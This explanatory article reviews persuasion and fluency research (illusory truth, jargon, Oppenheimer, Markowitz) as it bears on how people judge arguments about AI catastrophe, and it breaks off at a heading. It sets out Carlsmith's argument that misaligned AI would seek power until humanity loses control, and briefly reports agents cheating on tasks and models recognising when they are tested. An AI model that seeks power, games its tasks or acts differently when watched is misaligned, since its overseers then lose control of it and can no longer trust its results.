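# How prose style and jargon change how credible people find arguments about AI catastrophe

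## What is the difference between an argument and the way it is written?

Some researchers and writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. "AI catastrophe" refers to either outcome. Others think such a catastrophe is very unlikely. Arguments on both sides appear in philosophy papers, newspapers, popular books and specialist forums, in styles ranging from dense technical English to open alarm. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied for decades how the wording of a message affects its readers. Their work is relevant to how much the style of these arguments affects whether readers accept or dismiss them. To measure that effect, researchers need to keep the argument the same while changing the wording.

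### One argument in three styles

A leading version of the argument comes from a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Shortened to five premises, with the main objection to each in brackets, it runs:

1. Companies will become able to build AI systems that outperform the best people at work such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans (some critics doubt that the technology will get that far by 2070, Carlsmith's date).
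2. They will have strong incentives to build and use these systems (though visible harm along the way could lead governments to change the incentives).
3. Systems with acceptable goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look good enough to use (but engineers, unlike evolution, can pause the process, test the result and make changes).
4. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, since power helps with almost any goal (yet an agent can find power useful without pursuing it at any cost).
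5. This power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control (intelligence is not the same as power, and monitoring, tighter security or rival AI systems might stop it).

Conclusion: advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

The doubts about feasibility and the pursuit of power appear in a sceptical philosophy paper, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The other three come from Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Carlsmith also has a sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Using the word "catastrophe" in the conclusion assumes this premise, and Thorstad notes that some philosophers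 would deny it.

Each premise is a claim about what is likely if the earlier ones hold, so the conclusion is less likely than any single step. If five steps are each 80 per cent likely, the conclusion is about 33 per cent likely (0.8 to the fifth power). Carlsmith's own figures came to roughly 5 per cent by 2070, which he raised to above 10 per cent in 2022.

A specialist might put the argument like this:

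> It will become possible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, and people will have strong incentives to use them. Building systems that pursue the goals we intend will be much harder than building ones that don't but still seem good enough to use. Because power helps with many different goals, some of the flawed systems in use will seek it, and this will grow until humans permanently lose power. Each of these claims is probable if the ones before it are true. Advanced AI could therefore cause an existential catastrophe.

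In plain words:

> Companies will be able to build AI systems that can plan and that outperform the best people, and will have strong reasons to use them. Giving these systems the right goals will be much harder than making them look ready to use. Some will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, until people permanently lose control. Each step is likely if the one before it happens. So advanced AI could deprive humanity of its future.

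And in alarm:

> We have reason to be afraid, because advanced AI could destroy our future. Companies will be able to build AI that plans and far outperforms the best of us, and they will be strongly tempted to use it. Giving it the right goals will be much harder than making it look ready. Some systems will seek power, which is useful for almost any goal, until we lose control forever. Each of these steps is likely once the previous one has happened.

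Presentation is everything about a text that can change while its premises, evidence and conclusion stay the same. In these passages, it includes the vocabulary, the sentence length, the use of "us" instead of "people", and the command to be afraid. Substance is the premises, the evidence for them, and the inference from them to the conclusion. The two are hard to separate even in passages this short. "Immense" is a little stronger than "strong", so swapping one for the other slightly changes the claim. The technical passage uses "instrumental convergence" in place of an entire reason that the plain passage spells out, so an outsider who reads only the technical passage misses that reason.

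### When new words make a new claim

Changing "could" to "will" in the last sentence to give it more punch would alter the claim as well as the tone. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, it is true that catastrophe could happen, but the statement that it will happen has a 95 per cent chance of being false. A researcher who tests the effect of tone by giving one group the "could" text and another the "will" text has therefore introduced a confound, a second difference between the texts that could explain why readers rated them differently.

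Simplifying can have the same effect. In the summary of the report, Carlsmith writes that some misaligned systems will seek power "in high-impact ways". The full premise indicates a scale of more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. The summary is easier to read, but leaving out the figure makes it harder to prove wrong.

Instrumental convergence gives a subtler case. It is the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of it, from 2012, moves from the usefulness of such means to the conclusion that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad pulls this apart into claims of increasing strength:

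- Power would improve the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of punishment, because other things matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs the claim about permanent disempowerment, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the claim that power is useful. They do try to connect the two claims by arguing that training may leave AI systems with goals so far from human ones that nothing holds them back. Whether or not that argument works, a fluent sentence can hide the need for it. For example, "Some will seek power, useful for almost any goal" treats the usefulness of power as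 enough reason to expect AI systems to seek it.

### Four outcomes that studies often run together

Suppose a researcher gives each of the three passages to a different group of readers and measures four outcomes. The first is understanding, which the researcher can check by asking readers to restate the premises. The second is perceived argument quality, which is how good readers think the argument is, whether or not they are right. The third is credibility, which is how far readers believe the text or trust its author. Studies measure belief in the text and trust in the author separately. The fourth is change of belief, which is harder to observe because the researcher must either measure readers' beliefs before they read or compare them with a group that read something else.

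In *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, Petty and Briñol (2008) conclude from earlier research that people can learn what a message contains without changing their attitude, and can change their attitude without learning what it contains. A trusted source does not always make a message more persuasive. In two experiments they describe, people read a case for a new painkiller and only afterwards learned that it came from either a federal agency or a 14-year-old's class report. The agency's name made a strong case more persuasive but a weak case less persuasive, because readers who had already thought of objections became more confident in them.

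Perceived quality is especially easy to mistake for persuasion because, within a study, the people who rate a message highly may well be the people who agree with it. That correlation is across individual readers, so it doesn't show whether the higher-rated of two messages persuades more people on average.

In studies that measured belief and behaviour, changing how a message was written or presented has usually made little difference. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, drew on 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to use a strong or weak threat. The typical difference in persuasiveness was a correlation of about 0.10, or 1 per cent of the variation in people's responses, and the version that did better on average could easily do worse in the next study. These figures compare versions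 with each other, so both may have persuaded well. They also leave out understanding and trust in the author, where style could matter more.

### Two routes to persuasion

The best-known account of how readers respond to reasons is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. Readers with both the motive and the ability to elaborate take the central route, which means they weigh the reasons and agree or disagree based on their own thoughts about them. Readers who lack either take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the writer's apparent expertise or the number of reasons. Adding weak reasons to a case therefore raises agreement among people who only count them and lowers it among people who think them through. Attitudes based on cues also tend to fade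 sooner and are easier to change with a counter-argument.

The two routes are ends of a continuum, and Petty and Briñol stress that the same feature of a text can affect persuasion in several ways. Technical vocabulary might signal that the writer is an expert, or it might stop a lay reader from weighing the reasons at all. Processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a text, might sway someone who is hardly thinking, or make a careful reader more confident in thoughts they have already formed.

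To find out how hard people are thinking, researchers give some of them strong reasons for a proposal and others weak reasons for the same proposal. A wide gap in agreement between the two groups is a sign of careful reading. Petty and Cacioppo counted a message as strong if people told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* describes such pretests as common practice in persuasion research. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this definition makes it impossible for their model's main prediction to fail. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes him comparing the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to a report that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried."

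The objection is sound, but it weakens the older evidence less than one might expect. For the 2002 paper, two judges applied a checklist from argumentation theory to Petty and Cacioppo's own materials, eighteen short arguments for a compulsory final exam at American universities. About 25 per cent of the answers counted against the weak arguments and 3 per cent against the strong ones, so the persuasive arguments were also better by an outside standard. However, their predictions were not only better supported but also more attractive. For example, a strong argument predicted higher starting salaries, while a weak one predicted more anxiety for students. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, had already criticised these studies for mixing the probability of a consequence with its desirability.

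*A Normative And Empirical Approach* also reports an attempt to separate them. Sixty students in Nijmegen read a case for a new oral exam. The promised benefits were the same for everyone, but half of the students read a version with a flaw in the support for each benefit. One flawed passage credited the exam with a 34 per cent rise in grades but mentioned that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials at the same time. The flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who believed they would face the exam the following year, though groups of 15 are too small to rule out a modest effect. The students listed 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts, but only two concerned the flaws, which is strikingly few even though only half of the students had flaws to find. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied probability and desirability independently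 in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* and found that more desirable consequences did make a text more persuasive.

This is a problem for the debate about AI, because most people agree that human extinction would be bad but disagree about how probable it is. The Nijmegen students failed to notice faulty support for a claim about probability.

The model predicts that people who enjoy effortful thinking will distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments than other people do, but the evidence for this is mixed. Many Labs 3, a replication project with 2,365 participants, found that people in general judged stronger arguments more compelling, but it did not find the predicted difference, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Petty and two colleagues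 then revised the procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) tested the revised version on 1,219 people in nine places and did find the difference, but it was much smaller than originally reported, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in attitudes. The two routes are still useful for describing how people read, but they are a weak basis for predicting what a particular reader will do.

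### Why readers of this subject lean on cues

Arguments about AI catastrophe are hard for readers to evaluate, partly because they concern systems that do not yet exist. Kraus points out that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about hypothetical systems that would reason better than any human who has ever lived, so readers have nothing to inspect. The arguments also draw on many fields. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes comparisons with evolution, space probes, nuclear reactors and cybersecurity, and an engineer who knows reactors well may not know whether the comparison with AI is fair. Some of the literature is mathematical. Thorstad works through theorems about Markov decision problems, which model sequences of choices, and argues that they fail to establish the kind of power-seeking that the argument for catastrophe depends on. Few lay readers could check the theorems or the criticism,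 and they cannot simply defer to experts, because the experts disagree.

Readers may also lack motivation. To make some of the Nijmegen students care less, the researchers told them that the exam would be introduced in about ten years and at another university. AI catastrophe can feel at least that remote. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly as a reminder that many readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

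Readers in late 2026 have more direct evidence on some of the premises than Carlsmith's first readers had. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, which bears on the premise about capability. Evidence on the premise about goals comes from tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026, in which developers and outside testers caught agents cheating on their tasks and reported models that show signs of recognising when they are being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) had listed a similar awareness, of whether a system is in training or in use, among the argument's preconditions.

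Some evidence that readers can gather themselves points the other way. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. But a chatbot's answer is better evidence of what it understands than of what a powerful agent would do, just as cheating on a software task is very different from seizing power over people. Nobody can yet directly test the last premise, that power-seeking would grow until humanity lost control, so readers can judge it only by reasoning and analogy.

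## Does text that is easier to read seem more true?

Text that is easier to read sometimes seems more true, depending on what makes it easy. A claim tends to seem a little truer the second time people encounter it. Clearer print may have no such effect. Researchers have mostly tested how plainer words affect readers' opinion of the author rather than their belief in the text.

### How ease could turn into belief

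Processing fluency is how easy something feels to process, and it has many sources, such as dark print, short words and having read the sentence before. On the usual account, readers notice the ease but not its source, and interpret it in light of the question they are trying to answer. When they are judging whether a claim is true, ease suggests that the claim is familiar or fits what they already know, and both seem like reasons to believe it. The same ease may suggest a clear thinker if they are judging how clever the author is.

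Treating ease of reading as a sign of truth is often sensible. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, accept that fluency can be a legitimate sign of truth. A referee adds, in the paper's published *Peer Review File*, that ease tends to accompany coherence, social consensus and agreement with one's own knowledge. But ease from an irrelevant source, such as a legible font, feels much the same.

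If this account is right, ease and difficulty should affect judgments of truth less when readers can see that the cause is irrelevant, such as a faint photocopy. People can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 experiment in which people learned to associate easily visible statements with falsehood. They then rated statements they had read before as less likely to be true than new ones, the reverse of the usual result.

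### Repetition

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure claims, such as one about which country Gulliver visited second, and later judge a list that mixes those claims with new ones. Ye and colleagues combined 366 effect sizes from 182 such studies, with 31,184 participants. The average effect was 0.57 standard deviations, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, and 0.37 after correction for small-study bias.

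That bias arises because small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the published ones tend to exaggerate it. The correction relates each result to its imprecision and estimates what a perfectly precise study would have found. Many papers also left out statistics needed for the calculation, and the corrected figure ranges from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the assumptions made about the missing values. An effect of 0.37 means that the average person's rating of repeated statements would be higher than about 64 per cent of people's ratings of new ones, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect.

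The effect varies a good deal around this average. Ye and colleagues put it at 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but only 0.17 for news headlines. It was 0.10, and possibly zero, when people had judged whether each statement was true the first time they saw it, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. The protection from judging statements first seems to wear off after about two days. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but signs that a particular statement was false, such as corrective feedback, reversed the effect on average.

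Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, so readers evidently have much better clues to truth than whether they have seen something before.

Researchers dispute how much of the effect comes from ease. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports that people read repeated material faster, as the fluency account predicts, but also that repetition biased them towards answering "true". According to a rival account, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, and a well-connected statement seems true. Vogel and colleagues discuss an experiment that appears to favour this theory. Reading that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera made people quicker to process the claim that *Falstaff* was,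 but less inclined to believe it. Vogel and colleagues argue that reaction times don't separate how easy a sentence is to see from how easy it is to understand, and that only ease of understanding should affect whether it seems true.

Researchers also disagree about the role of knowledge. Earlier work found that repetition makes claims more believable even to people who know enough to reject them, which suggested that people judge a claim by how easy it is to process before consulting what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two experiments with 324 people that support the opposite order, in which people consult their knowledge first. If that is right, repetition should sway an AI researcher less than a newcomer, at least on points the researcher knows well.

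### Legibility

Researchers can make a statement easier to see without changing its words, which makes legibility a cleaner test of ease than repetition. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) used 229 students and 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some statements were in colours that stood out against a white background, and others were in colours that were harder to read. The students called the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more visible ones true more often than that. The difference was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes reading easier is likely to make a claim seem truer.

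Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, looked for the effect again in two online studies. They also tested a refinement of the theory, which predicts that a sudden switch from faint to clear text matters more than clarity itself. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours made reading easier. But neither the contrast nor the switch changed how true the statements seemed. After combining their results with earlier studies, they concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

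Vogel and colleagues did find an effect of contrast, in two experiments that also varied repetition. On a six-point scale of truth, strong contrast added 0.10 points in one experiment and 0.24 in the other. Repetition added 0.43 and 0.82, even though the repeated claims were paraphrased. When people instead rated how pretty the statements looked, contrast added a full point or more and repetition added little or nothing. Vogel and colleagues infer that people use ease of understanding to judge truth and ease of seeing to judge looks.

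The referee in the *Peer Review File* objects to inferences of this kind. Nobody had first checked that the change in contrast and the repetition made reading feel equally easy, so the comparison may only show that one manipulation was stronger. Even so, a more readable font seems like a poor way to persuade people of either side of the argument about AI.

### Wording

Rewording a statement is a riskier way to test this, because it can change the meaning as well as how easy the statement is to read. Some evidence suggests that wording directly affects belief. Vogel and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which rhyming aphorisms seemed truer than non-rhyming versions. The evidence is weaker for another finding, that concretely worded statements seem truer than abstract ones. Two attempts to replicate it, each with more than 200 people, found differences of about 0.1 standard deviations, too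 small to distinguish from zero.

Better-known experiments measured how readers judged the author instead. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) begins with a survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4 per cent of whom admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. Five experiments then tested whether this works. In the first, students read part of an application essay, decided whether to admit the applicant to graduate study in English, and said how confident they were. Oppenheimer combined the two answers into a score from −7 to 7. The other figures in the table are ratings of the author's intelligence on a seven-point scale.

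| Students | What made the text harder | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | The longest synonym for every noun, verb and adjective | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| 39 | A more complex translation of Descartes | 6.5 with Descartes named, 4.7 without | 5.6 with Descartes named, 4.0 without |
| 85 | The original long words of a sociology abstract, compared with shorter synonyms | 4.80 | 4.26 |
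| 51 | An italic font that was hard to read | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| 27 | A printer low on toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Oppenheimer's experiments build on one another. In the first, he used a thesaurus to choose the long words, so some may have been the wrong words. The second therefore used two published translations of the same paragraph. But one translator may have been more skilful, so for the third he took the abstract with the highest share of long words from a set of 25 and used a thesaurus to replace them with shorter ones. This raised the author's rating, which is hard to explain if thesaurus substitutions only make prose worse. The fourth experiment changed only the font.

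The low-toner experiment tested the prediction that readers won't hold difficulty against an author when its cause is obvious, in this case a faint, streaky page. Students overcorrected, and rated the author of the faint copy as more intelligent.

These five experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem. In two-sided tests, the results for the translations and the font are not statistically significant at the conventional threshold (p is about 0.06 and 0.10), and the result for the sociology abstract is almost exactly at it. The low-toner result is clearer but comes from 27 students. Only the first experiment gave reliable evidence that difficulty explained the lower ratings. There seems to be no published direct replication.

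The font and toner experiments are also hard to reconcile. Oppenheimer printed the instructions in the same odd font as the essay so that students would blame the experimenter for it, and the five students interviewed afterwards did. But students still marked the author down. Oppenheimer acknowledges that it is unclear how obvious the cause of the reading difficulty has to be before readers discount it. Until this is known, the theory can explain a result in either direction.

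The table also shows that putting Descartes's name on the passage raised the author's rating by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the simpler translation did.

### Simpler summaries and the scientists behind them

*From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) used texts closer to everyday science communication. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors for a short summary that non-specialists can follow. Markowitz had GPT-4 write simpler summaries from the abstracts of the same papers, then asked Americans online to rate "the scientist who wrote this summary" on seven-point scales.

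In the first of two experiments, 274 people rated scientists as more credible (4.72 against 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15), when their summaries were simpler. The second experiment had 250 people and 20 pairs of summaries, up from five. Scientists with simpler summaries again seemed less intelligent (5.07 against 5.24), but the gains in credibility and trustworthiness shrank to less than a tenth of a point, and neither was statistically significant. The most popular part of the finding, that simple writing makes scientists seem more trustworthy, therefore has weaker support than the finding that it makes them seem less intelligent.

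Simpler summaries more clearly improved readers' understanding. People who read one described the research more accurately in their own words, as graded by two language models, but did not do reliably better on a multiple-choice question.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the results to style alone. GPT-4 worked from the abstract, while the scientists knew the whole paper, so the summaries may have differed in content as well as style. Markowitz also told participants to judge "based on how the summary is written", which probably gave style more influence than it has in ordinary reading.

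### Do hard words make an author look clever?

Oppenheimer's students rated authors who used harder words as less intelligent, while Markowitz's readers rated them as more intelligent. A plausible explanation is that most of Oppenheimer's long words were unnecessary. An applicant who uses a thesaurus has chosen to be difficult, but a biologist may have no simpler way to name a protein, so readers may attribute the difficulty to the subject and credit the author with having mastered it. The toner experiment is consistent with this explanation, since readers who could blame the printer rated the author of the harder copy more highly.

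The sociology abstract is a partial exception. Its long words were the author's own, and replacing them with shorter ones still made the author seem more intelligent. Readers may expect less technical language from a sociologist than from a biologist. Oppenheimer mentions such expectations as a possible influence, but none of the five experiments tested them.

The readers also differed. Oppenheimer suggests that Stanford students may have understood the complex vocabulary and so been able to follow the content. Markowitz's readers reported understanding much less of the harder summaries. A reader who cannot tell whether a word is necessary may well assume that it is. Jargon can also make a weak explanation seem better.

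Markowitz's result deserves more weight for technical writing because the samples were larger and the result appeared twice. The effect was only less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, so a specialist who writes plainly about AI has little reason to worry about looking stupid.

### The easiness effect

Plain writing could also make readers overconfident, which is a more serious worry. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues reported that lay readers agree more with easy science texts and feel more confident about judging them without an expert. The researchers called this the easiness effect. A clear article about AI catastrophe could leave readers feeling qualified to settle the question, whether it argued that catastrophe was likely or that the idea was confused.

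Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, looked for a way to make a text easier to understand without making readers overconfident. They gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon, then asked how far they agreed with it, how certain they were, and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Avoiding jargon did not produce the overconfidence that earlier work had predicted, and it did not make the author seem less expert. It made the author seem to have more integrity and goodwill, and ease of reading helped explain these gains.

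Fick and colleagues ran a conceptual replication, testing the same idea with a different design. They did not find the easiness effect, but it could still appear elsewhere, for example when a text leaves out complications along with the jargon. However, with a sample this large, the result suggests that writers can cut jargon without automatically making readers overconfident.

Readers who understand a text better have some right to feel surer of their opinion of it, so greater confidence isn't necessarily a mistake. To show overconfidence, a study would have to compare how well readers think they can judge a claim with how well they actually can. A weaker desire to consult an expert isn't enough to show this by itself.

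### From trivia to a long, disputed argument

Ease is most likely to matter for trivia, because someone who has no idea whether Osorno is in Chile has little else to go on. A reader of a long argument about AI can also use the premises, the evidence, the author's reputation and often an existing opinion. Vogel and colleagues expect the influence of any one kind of ease to change, and in some cases weaken, when people have several clues to choose from. The smaller repetition effect for headlines is consistent with this. People reading about a disputed subject are also likely to ask whether each claim is true as they go, and repetition had the least effect when people did this.

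The experiments also differ from reading a single article about AI because people could usually compare repeated statements with new ones. In 361 of the 366 effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected, the same person judged both kinds, so each statement could seem more or less familiar by comparison. The other five effect sizes averaged 0.17, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or larger than the overall average.

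Other differences could make ease matter more in the debate than in the laboratory. People may hear that AI could kill everyone, or that such fears are science fiction, dozens of times over several years and in many different words. Ye and colleagues found no sign that paraphrasing weakens the effect of repetition, or that the effect is smaller for false statements than for true ones, so repetition could help whichever side a person hears more often. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that repetition also seems to work for statements of opinion, although most studies use trivia. Repetition may do less for a reader who finds human extinction by AI absurd, because it has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible claims.

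Small effects could also add up across an argument with several steps. If easier prose raised a reader's confidence in each of five steps from 80 to 82 per cent, confidence in the conclusion would rise from about 33 to 37 per cent. This assumes that the reader multiplies the probabilities, which few readers do. Nobody has measured this effect for the argument about AI, and the same arithmetic would apply to an easily read rebuttal with several steps.

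Text that is easier to read may also help readers see what is wrong with an argument. For example, newcomers can share Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence only if the text spells out the reasoning behind the phrase. Plain wording might therefore raise agreement with sound arguments and lower it for flawed ones. Oppenheimer's first experiment came closest to testing this, since its six essays varied in quality as well as difficulty. The effect of long words did not differ reliably between good and bad essays, but only about four students read each version of each essay, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

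## When does jargon make a weak explanation look better?

Jargon can make a weak explanation more satisfying if readers notice a gap and assume that the specialist words fill it. It does little for an explanation that is already complete, and it usually makes a text harder to follow. Researchers reached this answer by trying to reconcile two sets of experiments that seemed to conflict. In one set, jargon hindered readers and seemed to make them resist what they read. In the other, people preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, or research summaries with meaningless mathematics.

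### Jargon as an obstacle

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, asked 650 Americans to read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read versions that replaced those terms with simpler words. Readers rated how easy the text felt on a seven-point scale, and the average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it.

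Some readers could see a definition of each term by moving the cursor over it, but this made no detectable difference to how easy the text felt. Bullock and colleagues infer that jargon is a burden even when readers can find out what it means, but this inference is shaky because readers who never moved the cursor never saw a definition. The scale for how easy the text felt also asked whether the terms were familiar. Jargon consists of words that most people don't know, so some difference between text with and without jargon was almost guaranteed.

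People who found the paragraphs harder to read were more inclined to argue with them or feel pressured by them. Those who resisted more also saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues estimate that jargon raised resistance by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale by making the text feel harder. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure the difficulty caused the resistance. Someone who already distrusted self-driving cars might have found the text both harder to read and less convincing.

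The effect on ease is well supported, since people in later experiments also found texts with jargon harder to understand. The effect on resistance has less support. Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science* reports that a later study, in which jargon reduced people's interest in science, used the same participants as the earlier one, so it isn't independent evidence.

If the effect on resistance is real, difficult wording might make readers resist a writer's case that AI is dangerous, but it might also help that case by making the technology seem more dangerous.

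### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics

The opposite finding comes mainly from experiments on what psychologists call the seductive allure of neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, was circular because it only restated the finding. Some versions of both explanations also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuits, which added nothing to the reasoning.

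The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, according to a summary in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). But the neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, although not to experts. The experts liked the good explanations less when they contained neuroscience.

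The general effect has replicated fairly well. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), Weisberg and two colleagues mention one exact replication and two with new materials. In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (2023), Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments, with 13,088 participants in total, and found that adding neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

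The effect was larger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. It was also larger for text than for pictures of brains. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined the results of a well-known study of such pictures with ten new attempts to repeat it, and found that adding a picture made almost no difference to whether people agreed with an article.

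Whether neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones is less clear. Väth and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people online, using lightly edited versions of the original materials. People with little expertise gave explanations higher ratings when they included neuroscience, but the researchers found no evidence that the effect was larger for bad explanations. They had hoped for 1,000 participants, so they could have missed a modest difference. Participants were also poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and even some experts in neuroscience and related fields gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

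Mathematics can impress people in a similar way. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two published abstracts, one about food-sharing among foragers and the other about job-seekers with criminal records. One abstract, chosen at random, included an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points out of 100.

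The effect varied widely by field. The equation raised ratings by 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and by 13.9 among people with degrees in other subjects, such as education. It had no detectable effect on people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Experience of reading research did not weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. But this was one experiment with two abstracts. It apparently has not been directly replicated, and it measured opinions of research rather than of explanations.

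### Light from crushed candy

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, noticed that the two sets of experiments used different methods. Researchers who found that jargon did harm had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete texts and asked how understandable the result was. Researchers who found a benefit had mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were. Cruz and Lombrozo varied these features systematically in the first three of their nine experiments, which had 6,698 participants across all nine.

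In those three experiments, people read about obscure scientific subjects, including the light that some candy gives off when crushed. The plain circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light consists of electromagnetic waves. (Leptons are a family of particles that includes electrons.) A third replaced plain words with jargon and was about as long as the first: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Neither version with jargon explains why crushing candy would make particles collide, or why their collision would produce light.

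A separate group read complete explanations. For the candy, these described how crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy as visible light. Another group read minimal explanations, which gave only part of the mechanism. The table shows the plain versions' average ratings on seven-point scales and how much jargon changed them.

| Rating | Kind of explanation | Plain version | Change when jargon was added | Change when jargon replaced plain words |
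|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Satisfaction | Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Satisfaction | Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| Ease of understanding | Circular | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Ease of understanding | Minimal | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Ease of understanding | Complete | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Only the circular explanations became more satisfying. The changes of −0.02, −0.08 and −0.10 are too small to distinguish from zero. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) notes that people tend to prefer longer explanations, so length may account for some of the gain from added jargon. But circular explanations also gained 0.40 points when jargon replaced plain words and the length stayed about the same. People found those versions harder to understand but more satisfying.

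Even with added jargon, circular explanations were rated about 3.5 on average, which is below the middle of the scale and well below the 4.4 for complete explanations without jargon.

These results resolve most of the conflict. Bullock and colleagues had replaced plain words with jargon in informative paragraphs, and in the new experiments replacement also did the most harm to understanding. *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025), a commentary on the new experiments, says scientists who write for the public face a dilemma because technical language conveys precision and authority but simpler language is clearer. Shulman also worked on the 2019 experiment. The choice seems fairly easy for a writer with a complete explanation, because jargon made such explanations harder to understand and no more satisfying.

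### How unfamiliar words seem to fill a gap

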